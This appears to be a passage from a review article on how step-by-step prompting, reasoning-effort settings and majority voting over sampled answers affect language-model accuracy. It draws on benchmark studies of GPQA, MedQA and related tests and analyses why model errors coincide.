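Few-shot prompts that include worked reasoning have also lost much of their value, at least in mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared them with a plain request to reason step by step on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of problems. The plain request usually did as well or better once the researchers corrected an error in the grading program. The program had taken the last number in the output as the answer, but models given no examples often put the answer in a marked box, which made the examples seem to help on GSM8K.

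The researchers tried several methods of choosing better examples and had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max write new ones, but only a few combinations beat the plain request, and only slightly. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" often made little difference, which suggests that strong models made little use of the content. Older or very small models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, did gain from examples.

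Both prompts asked for steps, so this comparison tests only the effect of the examples, and only in mathematics. Examples may still be worth including when the task requires an unusual format, as they were with patient records.

### What effort settings do for current models

Sun and colleagues measured GPQA Diamond accuracy at each effort setting on eight models from 2026, with four attempts per question. The table covers seven of them. The eighth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 73.4% with reasoning off, 89.8% at low effort and 89.9% at high effort.

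| Model | Reasoning off | Low | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.0% | 81.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.6% | 86.1% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 91.0% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.8% | 78.8% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.7% | – | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| Inkling | 67.4% | 65.3% | 84.3% | 87.9% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 84.2% | 91.5% | 94.3% |

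The researchers used a standard OpenAI question template, which tells the model to think step by step. The "off" column therefore shows roughly how accurate each model is with the prompt but without built-in reasoning. Accuracy at the highest reasoning setting is 8 to 26 points higher, so the prompt is a weak substitute for trained reasoning on these questions. But on Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling, the prompt did about as well as low-effort reasoning, with differences of 2 to 3 points that are within the margin of error.

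Most models gained little when reasoning effort rose from high to the highest setting. Higher effort also turns some correct answers into wrong ones. When Inkling went from low to medium effort, it solved 21 more questions in at least one of four attempts, but failed all four attempts on five questions it had solved at low effort. Sun and colleagues point out that some of these reversals are due to chance.

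They recommend starting at the lowest effort and moving to the highest only if a check shows that the answer is wrong. On GPQA this cut the median cost by 41.5% compared with always using the highest setting, without lowering the success rate. But the check was the answer key, which a patient or a lawyer's client doesn't have. Learning that a first answer is wrong is also a large hint on a question with four options.

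On the US medical licensing questions in MedQA, the choice between low and high reasoning effort now makes little difference to accuracy. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested three models at both settings on 1,273 questions. With higher effort, GPT-6 Luna got 13 more questions right and Qwen3.8-27B got 17 more, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 12 fewer. All three changes could be due to chance. Turning reasoning on at all made a much larger difference, raising Kimi K2.5's accuracy from 85.0% to 94.5%, but it also raised the model's cost about fiftyfold and its median response time from under 2 seconds to 44.

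### How much is left to gain

On some tests, the best models already score so high that neither a prompt nor an effort setting can add more than a few points. In Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% at its second-highest effort setting and 96.1% at its highest. A model that scores 96.3% gets about seven questions wrong, and some of those may have faulty answer keys. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have levelled off near the top, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page. The best MedQA score in Freyer and colleagues' comparison was 96.9%, by GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort.

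Other medical tests leave more room for improvement. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on four question sets. The best scores were 94.7% on MedQA, 89.1% on MedBullets (clinical cases for exam preparation), 83.8% on MedMCQA and 81.6% on PubMedQA. The PubMedQA score is only 0.4 points above the 81.2% that GPT-4 reached in 2023.

Removing the answer options from the three sets other than PubMedQA cut the average accuracy of 12 models from 82.3% to 50.9%. The models also wrote much less without options. Qwen 3.5 9B, for example, went from about 5,700 tokens per question, counting the prompt, to about 530. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from shorter reasoning, and asking for steps or raising the effort setting might recover some of it. Leading models reached only about 60% on questions built from real clinical records, according to *Medical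 Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026).

More reasoning effort improves results on some specialised tasks, but not measurably on others. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026), five current models diagnosed faults in industrial machines with 33% to 64% accuracy. Although these scores left room to improve, moving from low to high effort changed them by only −1.4 to +5.6 points. All the changes were within the margin of error, though 72 cases may be too few to detect a real gain. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), the Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with effort on 38 tasks that required judgement about physics, and GPT-6 Astra improved less but still clearly. Longer thinking usually adds little on factual recall, as the SimpleQA results showed.

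### Who still needs the prompt

Step-by-step prompts are still useful for models that don't reason by themselves, and for reasoning models with reasoning switched off to save time. Hospitals are likely users. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that patient data often can't leave the institution, so staff may have to use a small model that runs on the hospital's own hardware.

A model trained to reason needs enough tokens to finish its reasoning. MedGemma 4B scored 41.9% on MedMCQA when its chain of thought was capped at 256 tokens. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests, it scored 73.0% on 1,000 MedMCQA questions, using about 1,800 tokens per question including the prompt. The two studies used different software and questions, but the gap strengthens the suspicion that the cap caused much of the earlier loss in accuracy.

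Choosing a better small model can matter more than the prompt. On MedQA, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5%, a wider gap than any average gain from the step-by-step prompt in the Wharton tests. Small models can also now reason without being told to. In results cited by *Exstill*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 41.7% on graduate-level science with reasoning off and 55.9% with it on.

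Low cost is no longer a good reason to use a non-reasoning model through an online service. In Freyer and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Luna at low effort scored 94.2% on MedQA for under 8 cents per 1,000 questions, while Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off scored 85.0% for 13 cents.

In one small exception, Ma and Hewitt found that the prompt slightly improved reasoning models' factual recall, but not their results on MATH. They suspect that developers have trained these models to reason well when solving mathematics problems but not when recalling facts.

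## When does voting over many sampled answers help?

Voting raises accuracy on a question if the answer the model gives most often is right, and lowers it if that answer is wrong. Voting can therefore improve a model's average score on a test while making it less accurate on most of the questions.

### Two possible answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one with probability p on each attempt. A majority vote over three samples is right if all three are right, with probability p³, or if exactly two are, with probability 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.6, the total is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so voting raises accuracy from 60% to 64.8%. At p = 0.4, the total is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352, so voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 35.2%.

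For any odd number of votes n, the probability that the vote is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With 101 votes, majority voting raises 60% accuracy to about 98% and lowers 40% accuracy to about 2%. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) traces the formula behind these figures to a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

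The formula assumes that the votes are independent. For repeated samples from one model this is nearly true, because each run draws a new answer from the same probabilities. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, compared five separate sessions with one small model and found that its success rate on a given problem hardly changed between them. But a model that favours a wrong answer will favour it in every run, because the probabilities stay the same.

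### More than two answers

With more than two options, an answer can win the vote with less than half the samples. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives it, so the vote settles on the modal answer, the one the model gives most often. Bay and Yearick prove that the accuracy of the vote over a whole test therefore approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is right:

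$$\text{accuracy of the vote} \;\to\; \Pr_q\!\left[\arg\max_a\, p_q(a) = c_q\right]$$

Here p_q(a) is the probability that the model answers a to question q, and c_q is the right answer. With enough samples, a right answer with probability 0.3 wins the vote if the three wrong answers have probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, but a right answer with probability 0.4 loses to a wrong one with probability 0.45. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows that if the right answer and its only serious rival are equally likely, the vote is equally likely to pick either one, however many samples there are.

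Bay and Yearick measured how often a right answer wins the vote without a majority. They drew 256 samples from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, for each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Voting accuracy reached 45% by about 64 samples and barely changed after that, although the right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but with wrong answers that differed from one another.

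Wrong votes can scatter widely on mathematics problems like these, because a wrong answer can be almost any number. On a four-option exam, they all fall on three letters. The correct answer can't be the most likely one if its probability is below 25%, and it must be if its probability is above 50%. Between those values, it depends on whether the wrong votes are spread out or concentrated on one tempting option, such as azithromycin in the simvastatin question. A long list of possible answers doesn't guarantee a large gain either. On 1,500 clinical cases with over 100 possible diseases, *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* reports that a vote among 20 voters beat the best single model by only 1.8 points.

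The number of samples needed depends on the gap between the right answer's probability and the runner-up's. If the right answer leads, the chance of a wrong vote falls exponentially as samples are added, and if it trails, the chance of a right vote falls exponentially, according to *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026). *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) gives a sufficient number for an error rate of at most δ when the gap is Δ:

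$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a 5% error rate, the formula gives 150 samples. This is an overestimate, since the exact calculation for two answers gives about 65. The formula is mainly useful for showing how the number of samples needed grows as the gap between the probabilities narrows. A gap one tenth as wide takes a hundred times as many samples.

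### A worked example

Suppose a test has ten questions. On four of them, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.6. On the other six, it gives the right answer with probability 0.2 and a particular wrong answer more often. Its average accuracy with a single sample is (4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.2) ÷ 10, or 36%. With enough votes, it gets the first four right every time and the other six wrong every time, so its accuracy is 40%. Voting raises the average by four points but lowers accuracy on six of the ten questions from 20% to zero.

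The table shows the steps in between, assuming that all the wrong votes on each question go to the same answer.

| Votes | Accuracy on the four | Accuracy on the six | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 65% | 10% | 32% |
| 7 | 71% | 3% | 30% |
| 101 | 98% | 0% | 39% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 40% |

Average accuracy falls before it rises, because a few votes are enough to make the model get the six hard questions wrong, while its accuracy on the four easier ones improves slowly. It takes about 40 votes to return to the initial 36%. Someone who tried only three or seven samples would conclude that voting harms this model, even though it helps with a hundred.

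### The original results

This problem did not appear in the early results on arithmetic. In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency with 40 samples on four models and six sets of arithmetic problems, and accuracy rose in every case. Besides its 18-point gain on GSM8K, PaLM's accuracy rose from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, and from 79.0% to 86.6% on SVAMP, a set of short word problems. The smallest model gained 3 to 7 points. Most of the improvement usually came from the first five or ten samples.

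Voting improved PaLM's scores less on most of the tests of general knowledge and common sense, adding 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 3.5 on a set of difficult school science questions. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, using a single chain of thought instead of answering directly lowered PaLM's score from 85.8% to 81.0%, but voting over chains raised it to 88.4%.

Part of the gain from the first few votes may only recover accuracy lost by sampling instead of decoding greedily. Wang and colleagues compared voting with greedy decoding, not with a single sample. On AQuA, their smallest model scored 23.6% with greedy decoding, about 19.7% with one sampled chain and about 24.9% with a vote over five chains. The single-sample score varied by several points between runs, but the comparison suggests that the gain from voting looks larger when measured against one random sample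 than against greedy decoding.

Wang and colleagues also found that on GSM8K the vote was more often right when more of the samples agreed. They suggested using low agreement as a warning that an answer is unreliable.

### How accuracy can rise and then fall

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that adding votes sometimes raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. They attribute this to tests that mix easy questions, which they define as those the vote would get right with enough votes, and hard questions, which it would get wrong.

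Suppose there are two possible answers. A share α of the questions are easy, with a probability p₁ of a right answer above one half, and the rest are hard, with a probability p₂ below one half. Adding two votes to an odd number K changes average accuracy in proportion to

$$\alpha\,[p_1(1-p_1)]^{M}(2p_1-1)\;-\;(1-\alpha)\,[p_2(1-p_2)]^{M}(1-2p_2), \qquad M=\frac{K+1}{2}$$

The first term is the gain on easy questions and the second is the loss on hard ones. Both shrink as M grows, but p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so the effect lasts longest on questions where the model's answers are most evenly split between right and wrong. If those are the hard questions, the losses continue after the gains have stopped.

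If each sampled answer has a 0.85 probability of being correct on half of a test's questions and 0.4 on the other half, average accuracy is 62.5% with one sample and 64.6% with three. With more samples it falls, slowly at first, towards 50%. In the ten-question example, accuracy fell first and rose later because the easy questions had probabilities closer to one half than the hard ones did.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on questions that included high-school physics from MMLU, and found that accuracy rose and then fell as they sampled more answers. They looked most closely at AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims to fact-check, each with four possible verdicts, where they increased the number of calls from 2 to 1,000. On one claim the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so a large vote got it right. On another it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and the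 same wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large vote always got it wrong.

They also show how to estimate the best number of calls from a small sample of questions with known answers. The estimate is a single number for the whole task, so a user can't use it to decide whether to trust the vote on a particular question.

### Graduate-level science

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) counted how many questions voting harms. The study used all 198 GPQA Diamond questions and two small models not trained in long reasoning, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, with at least 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7. Bahuguna used 47 of the questions to form hypotheses, fixed four predictions with numerical thresholds, and tested them on the other 151.

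The main prediction was that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of the questions. It did so on 60.3% of the 151 for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. The other three predictions, about how little simple signals would help, also held. These are the results for all 198 questions:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
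| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| – biology (19 questions) | 36.8% | 42.1% |
| – chemistry (93) | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| – physics (86) | 50.0% | 67.4% |

As in the worked example, average accuracy rises a little even though accuracy falls on most questions, because the gains are larger than the losses. The largest loss on a single question was 47 points with Qwen and 46 with Llama, and the largest gain was 66 points with Qwen and 70 with Llama.

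Chemistry had the highest share of harmed questions for both models. Bahuguna doesn't explain the differences between subjects, and the biology figures are based on only seven and eight harmed questions. Chemistry may be the subject in which these models' most common answer is most often wrong.

The headline figures sound worse than they are because they count any loss of accuracy, however small. With 64 samples, the vote on a question is in effect either right or wrong, and a wrong vote counts as a loss if even one of the samples was right. Qwen's vote was wrong on 63.1% of the questions, and voting did harm on nearly all of these (56.6% of all questions). On the other questions where the vote was wrong, the model was almost never right to begin with.

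The share of harmed questions therefore depends closely on how hard the test is for the model. With many samples, voting can't harm more questions than the vote gets wrong. The best models now score about 96% on GPQA Diamond with single answers. If a model's vote scored 96%, voting could harm at most about 4% of the questions.

The rise in the average also calls for some caution. Qwen gained 2.7 points, or about five questions, with 64 times the computation. All of that gain came from the 47 questions used to form the hypotheses, which happened to be easier. Voting raised Qwen's accuracy on those from 41.8% to about 53%, but left it at 31.8% on the other 151. Llama did improve on the 151, from 25.2% to 30.5%.

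On average, voting helped slightly more than it hurt, and the average is what matters to someone who can't tell beforehand whether voting will help with their question. The number of questions it harmed would matter more if people could recognise those questions in advance.

### Signals that might show when to vote

Bahuguna first estimated how much such a method could gain. If someone with the answer key chose the best number of samples for each question, from 1 to 64, accuracy would be 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are too high because the same samples were used both to choose the number and to measure accuracy. Corrected for this, the possible gain over a single sample is probably 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

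The most obvious signal is agreement among the samples. Bahuguna sorted the questions by the share of samples that gave the winning answer, and checked how often that answer was right:

| Share of samples behind the winning answer | Qwen: winner right | Llama: winner right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% of 56 questions | 30.4% of 79 |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% of 83 | 33.3% of 84 |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% of 59 | 28.6% of 35 |

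Agreement among Llama's samples did not indicate that an answer was right. When at least three quarters of them agreed, the answer was still wrong 71% of the time. Agreement was more informative for Qwen, but its most common answer was still right on only 52.5% of the questions with that level of agreement, compared with about 30% of the others. These results differ sharply from what Wang and colleagues found on school arithmetic, and Bahuguna leaves the cause open. The next section discusses why wrong answers coincide.

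Bahuguna then used agreement to decide how many samples to draw. The system drew eight samples and accepted the most common answer if at least six agreed on it. Otherwise, it voted over 64. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, each about a tenth of a percentage point lower than when the system always voted over 64. The rule used 63% as many samples for Qwen and 71% as many for Llama, so it saved computation but did not improve the answers.

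That outcome follows largely from the rule itself. If six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually return the same answer, so the rule mostly decides how many samples to draw before returning it. When the most common answer is wrong, drawing fewer samples only improves the chance of getting the right answer by luck. To do better, a system would need some basis for preferring a less common answer.

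The second signal was entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. High entropy means the model is uncertain. Bahuguna averaged entropy over each chain of thought in four samples, accepted their leading answer if the average was low, and otherwise voted over 64 samples. On the 151 questions, Qwen scored 31.8% with this rule, the same as with one sample or a full vote. Llama scored 30.5%, the same as with a full vote. Bahuguna had chosen the cut-off on the same questions, which should have made the rule look better than it is.

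This failure occurred because the signal measured how predictable the prose was and barely reflected the choice of answer. Qwen's chains averaged 602 tokens, of which only one was the answer. Average entropy was 0.2232 for the whole chain and 0.2237 without the answer token.

The third signal avoids this by using only the answer token. It is the gap in log-probability between the letter the model chose and the next most likely letter. Bahuguna sampled Qwen again on all 198 questions to record it. Before the final test, which used 69 questions not used in any earlier analysis, Bahuguna predicted that even samples that disagreed with the winning answer would show large gaps. The median gap for those samples was at least 20.4, which corresponds to odds of several hundred million to one in favour of the chosen letter.

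So the model gives its chosen letter a probability close to 1, whichever letter it is, probably because the chain of thought has already determined the answer. The samples differ because their chains differ, and the probability of the final letter doesn't show which chain went wrong.

The signal does provide some information when comparing different questions. Across all questions, 82.0% of right answers and 76.2% of wrong ones had a gap above 10. But when Bahuguna compared right and wrong samples for the same question, the difference was −1.4 points, which was within the margin of error. A large gap is therefore weak evidence that the model can answer a question, but no evidence that one sample for that question is better than another. Bahuguna tested only Qwen and did not build a voting rule from the signal, so it might still be useful in a more elaborate rule.

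### Small models and one hard test

Bahuguna's results come from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on a single test. Llama's single-sample accuracy was 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen is the more informative case. GPQA's question writers also made the wrong options plausible, which makes wrong votes more likely to collect on one of them. Each model saw a question's options in the same order every time, so a preference for one position could influence all 64 votes. Medprompt, a method described later, shuffles the options between samples to reduce this effect.

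The rise and fall in accuracy that Chen and colleagues describe did not appear either. GPQA Diamond contains both easy and hard questions for these models, but Qwen's accuracy on the 151 test questions stayed within about half a percentage point from one vote to 64.

Bahuguna tried to repeat the experiment with models trained to reason, but QwQ-32B wasn't available from the hosting service and the budget was too small for the other models' long outputs. MiniMax-M2.7 finished only 65% of its answers within 16,384 tokens, and Qwen3.5-9B finished none within 4,096. Scoring only the finished answers would have favoured questions that need little reasoning, so Bahuguna could not measure the share of expert questions on which voting harms a reasoning model.

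Some evidence on reasoning models comes from mathematics. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled 16 answers per question from each of three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition questions. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time on average, and the right answer appeared somewhere among the 16 samples 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer had been outvoted in 43% of cases. In the other 57%, no sample contained it, so no method of choosing among the samples could have found it.

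## Why do samples and models agree on wrong answers, and can the vote be repaired?

A vote can't correct an error that a model repeats in most of its samples. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's greedy answer to a short factual question, drew 15 more samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. They tested Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. On a set of science questions, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly with model size, while other errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models, and sampling again will not expose them.

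Tan and colleagues also tested methods of detecting errors. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a method that measures how much the samples differ in meaning scored 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on other errors. The low score follows almost from the definition, since samples that all agree show no variation. A more telling result is that a classifier trained on the model's hidden states also did worse on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.92 on other errors.

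### Agreement on a letter

Samples can agree because the model favours a position in the list of options. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini 48 GPQA Diamond questions, with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was listed there.

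GPT-4.1 mini's voting accuracy also fell from 50% to 29% when the options changed position, though with only 48 questions, much of that drop could be chance. The preference may be weaker in other models. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, after accounting for overall skill, a preference for certain answer letters was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, but that result depended on one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B. Shuffling the options between samples spreads these errors over different answers, so a vote can remove some of them, but shuffling doesn't help when a model has learned something false.

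### Reasoning concentrates the errors

Neither Tan and colleagues nor Ding tested how reasoning affects repeated errors. Comparing different models makes this effect hard to isolate, because reasoning models usually also differ from others in training data and size. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) instead used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that let users switch reasoning off. Each model answered every question eight times in both modes, on GPQA Diamond, 300 MMLU-Pro questions and three sets of mathematics problems. Including four other models, the study collected 74,944 samples.

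Althoubi measures concentration with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, then

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, with four answering B and two answering C. There are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of wrong samples. In 4 × 3 = 12 of them both samples answer B, and in 2 × 1 = 2 both answer C, so 14 of the 30 pairs match and the index is 0.47. If the six were split evenly over three wrong options, the index would be 0.2, and if all six answered B, it would be 1.

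The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons:

| Test | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |

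If the comparisons were independent, the index would rise in all ten by chance about once in a thousand times. They are not fully independent, because they share two models and five tests. A model also makes fewer errors with reasoning on, so the remaining errors might come from questions with a more tempting wrong answer. To check this, Althoubi kept only the questions on which a model made at least two errors in each mode. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, for example from 0.642 to 0.771 on 94 GPQA questions with the 8-billion-parameter model.

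Althoubi argues that a preference for certain answer positions can't explain the rise, because the weights and the options were the same in both modes. That goes a little too far, since reasoning could change the strength of the preference. But the rise also appears in mathematics, where there are no options to prefer. Faulty answer keys could account for some of the rise. If the key is wrong, a model that reasons well will reach the same correct answer every time, and the grader will count that as a repeated error.

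### Why voting loses so little

If reasoning models' wrong answers coincide more often, voting should help those models less, but the study's results don't clearly show this. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight added 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 for the four others. But the reasoning models started at about 95%, and both groups gained about a quarter of the points they could have gained. On GPQA Diamond, the reasoning models gained more, 5.3 points against 3.5.

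The concentration of errors lowers overall accuracy only slightly. When most samples are right, the vote is right however the errors are distributed, so concentration matters only on questions that the model mostly gets wrong. Reasoning makes those questions rarer. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions with fewer than half the samples right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

Most of that reduction comes from mathematics. On GPQA Diamond the share fell from 47.0% to 33.9% for the smaller model and from 38.8% to 27.3% for the larger, and on MMLU-Pro it also fell only about 1.5-fold. The reasoning models are still mostly wrong on about three in ten graduate science questions. Across all five tests, on questions where only a minority of samples was right, the vote was right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

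### Weighting votes by confidence

An obvious repair is to give more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) attaches a confidence score to each chain and adds up the scores instead of the votes:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i=a)\,\tilde c_i$$

Here c̃ᵢ is the rescaled score of sample i. The paper calculates that a model with 60% accuracy needs 40 samples to reach 90% with a plain vote, but fewer than 10 if right answers weigh twice as much as wrong ones. The calculation assumes that confidence separates right samples from wrong ones on the same question, but Bahuguna found that it did not on GPQA.

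Althoubi tested the idea with seven weighting methods on eight models and five tests, making 280 combinations. The methods based their weights on signals such as the probability of the answer, the length of the chain and the number of hedging words, and one method combined six signals. None of the 280 combinations beat the plain vote after correction for multiple testing. Before correction, five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

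The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Because so few answers changed, the tests could hardly have detected a small benefit. There may be one, since the average gain on the largest question set was 0.15 points. A signal can also be misleading. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, more probable answers were more likely to be right with reasoning off but less likely to be right with it on, at least after accounting for the other signals.

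Other results are similar. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a model trained to state its confidence scored 78.59% on TriviaQA with a plain vote over 16 samples and 79.05% when the votes were weighted by confidence. Taking the most confident sample gave 77.75%. At least one sample was right on 87.19% of the questions, so weighting achieved about a twentieth of the possible gain over the plain vote.

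*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) goes further and discards low-confidence chains before the vote. Althoubi's tests, which used only eight samples per question, don't cover this. Discarding most chains requires generating many to begin with. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that the original results used 512 chains. With 128, weights of this kind barely changed the vote.

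### Asking different models

Different models can make the same errors, even though they don't share weights as samples from one model do. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models closed-book on 305 four-option questions. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% scored by the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure may be too high if it includes questions that only one model failed, because agreement on those is automatically 100%.

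At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but fifteen models guessing at random would include a right answer on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of four-option questions. The result therefore doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group collectively knows the answers but voting can't extract them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows how much it matters whether questions come with answer options. With the options included, at least one of the 52 models tested was right on every one of 130 GPQA Diamond questions. When Chen removed the options, no model correctly answered 10 of 79 questions.

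Shared errors only partly explain why the Colombian vote lost. Ten of the 15 models scored below 80%, one as low as 57.7%, and each counted as much as Gemini in the vote. Chen found the same problem with groups of three drawn from 15 models, where the vote on MMLU-Pro was on average 10 points worse than the group's best member. The Colombian vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and was about ten points above their average. Voting is therefore a reasonable choice only for someone who doesn't know which model is best.

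The questions that nearly every model failed show some of the causes. Two depended on a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and one on a 2024 ruling of the Constitutional Court that was too recent for the models to have learned. Two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, and models tend to choose a concrete option instead. One had a misprint in an option. More voters would not help with any of these, but supplying the text of the resolution and the ruling might help with the three questions that depended on them.

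The same pattern appears outside Colombia. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. Among 71 models tested on four-option exam questions from MMLU, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. Some of the agreement among accurate models may again come from faulty answer keys, because MMLU questions with errors make up a larger share of a strong model's recorded mistakes.

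### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts the correlation between models into a number of independent votes. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the errors of nine models from seven developers had an average correlation of 0.391. Their nine votes were therefore equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Weighting the models by their accuracy closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent voters. The questions don't require expert knowledge, and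 people disagree on many of them, so some of the shared errors may be defensible.

Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation, but this does less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two models are both wrong as

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

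where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For two models that are each wrong a quarter of the time, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the result from 13% to 11%. Reducing both error rates to a fifth, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to about 10%. The two correlations are ones that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across families, when they used hidden states to read off whether a model accepted a claim. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them, and with a second way of reading the states, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

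### Where combined answers did better

Combining different models has an advantage over sampling one model repeatedly when the models are about equally good. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared combining answers from three different models with combining three samples from the best one. The different models scored 2.7 points higher on average, and higher in all 60 splits of the data. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42, against 0.80 for samples from one model. In mathematics the advantage was 2 points and could be due to chance.

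In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined five models' open-ended diagnoses of 2,133 medical cases. They matched each diagnosis to a code in a standard medical vocabulary so that synonyms counted as the same answer. Each model listed up to five diagnoses, and a diagnosis scored more if it ranked higher or came from a model that had done well on other cases. The combined list contained the right diagnosis more often than any single model's list. Its first choice was only about as accurate as the best model's, so the method mainly helps doctors who want a list of possibilities to consider.

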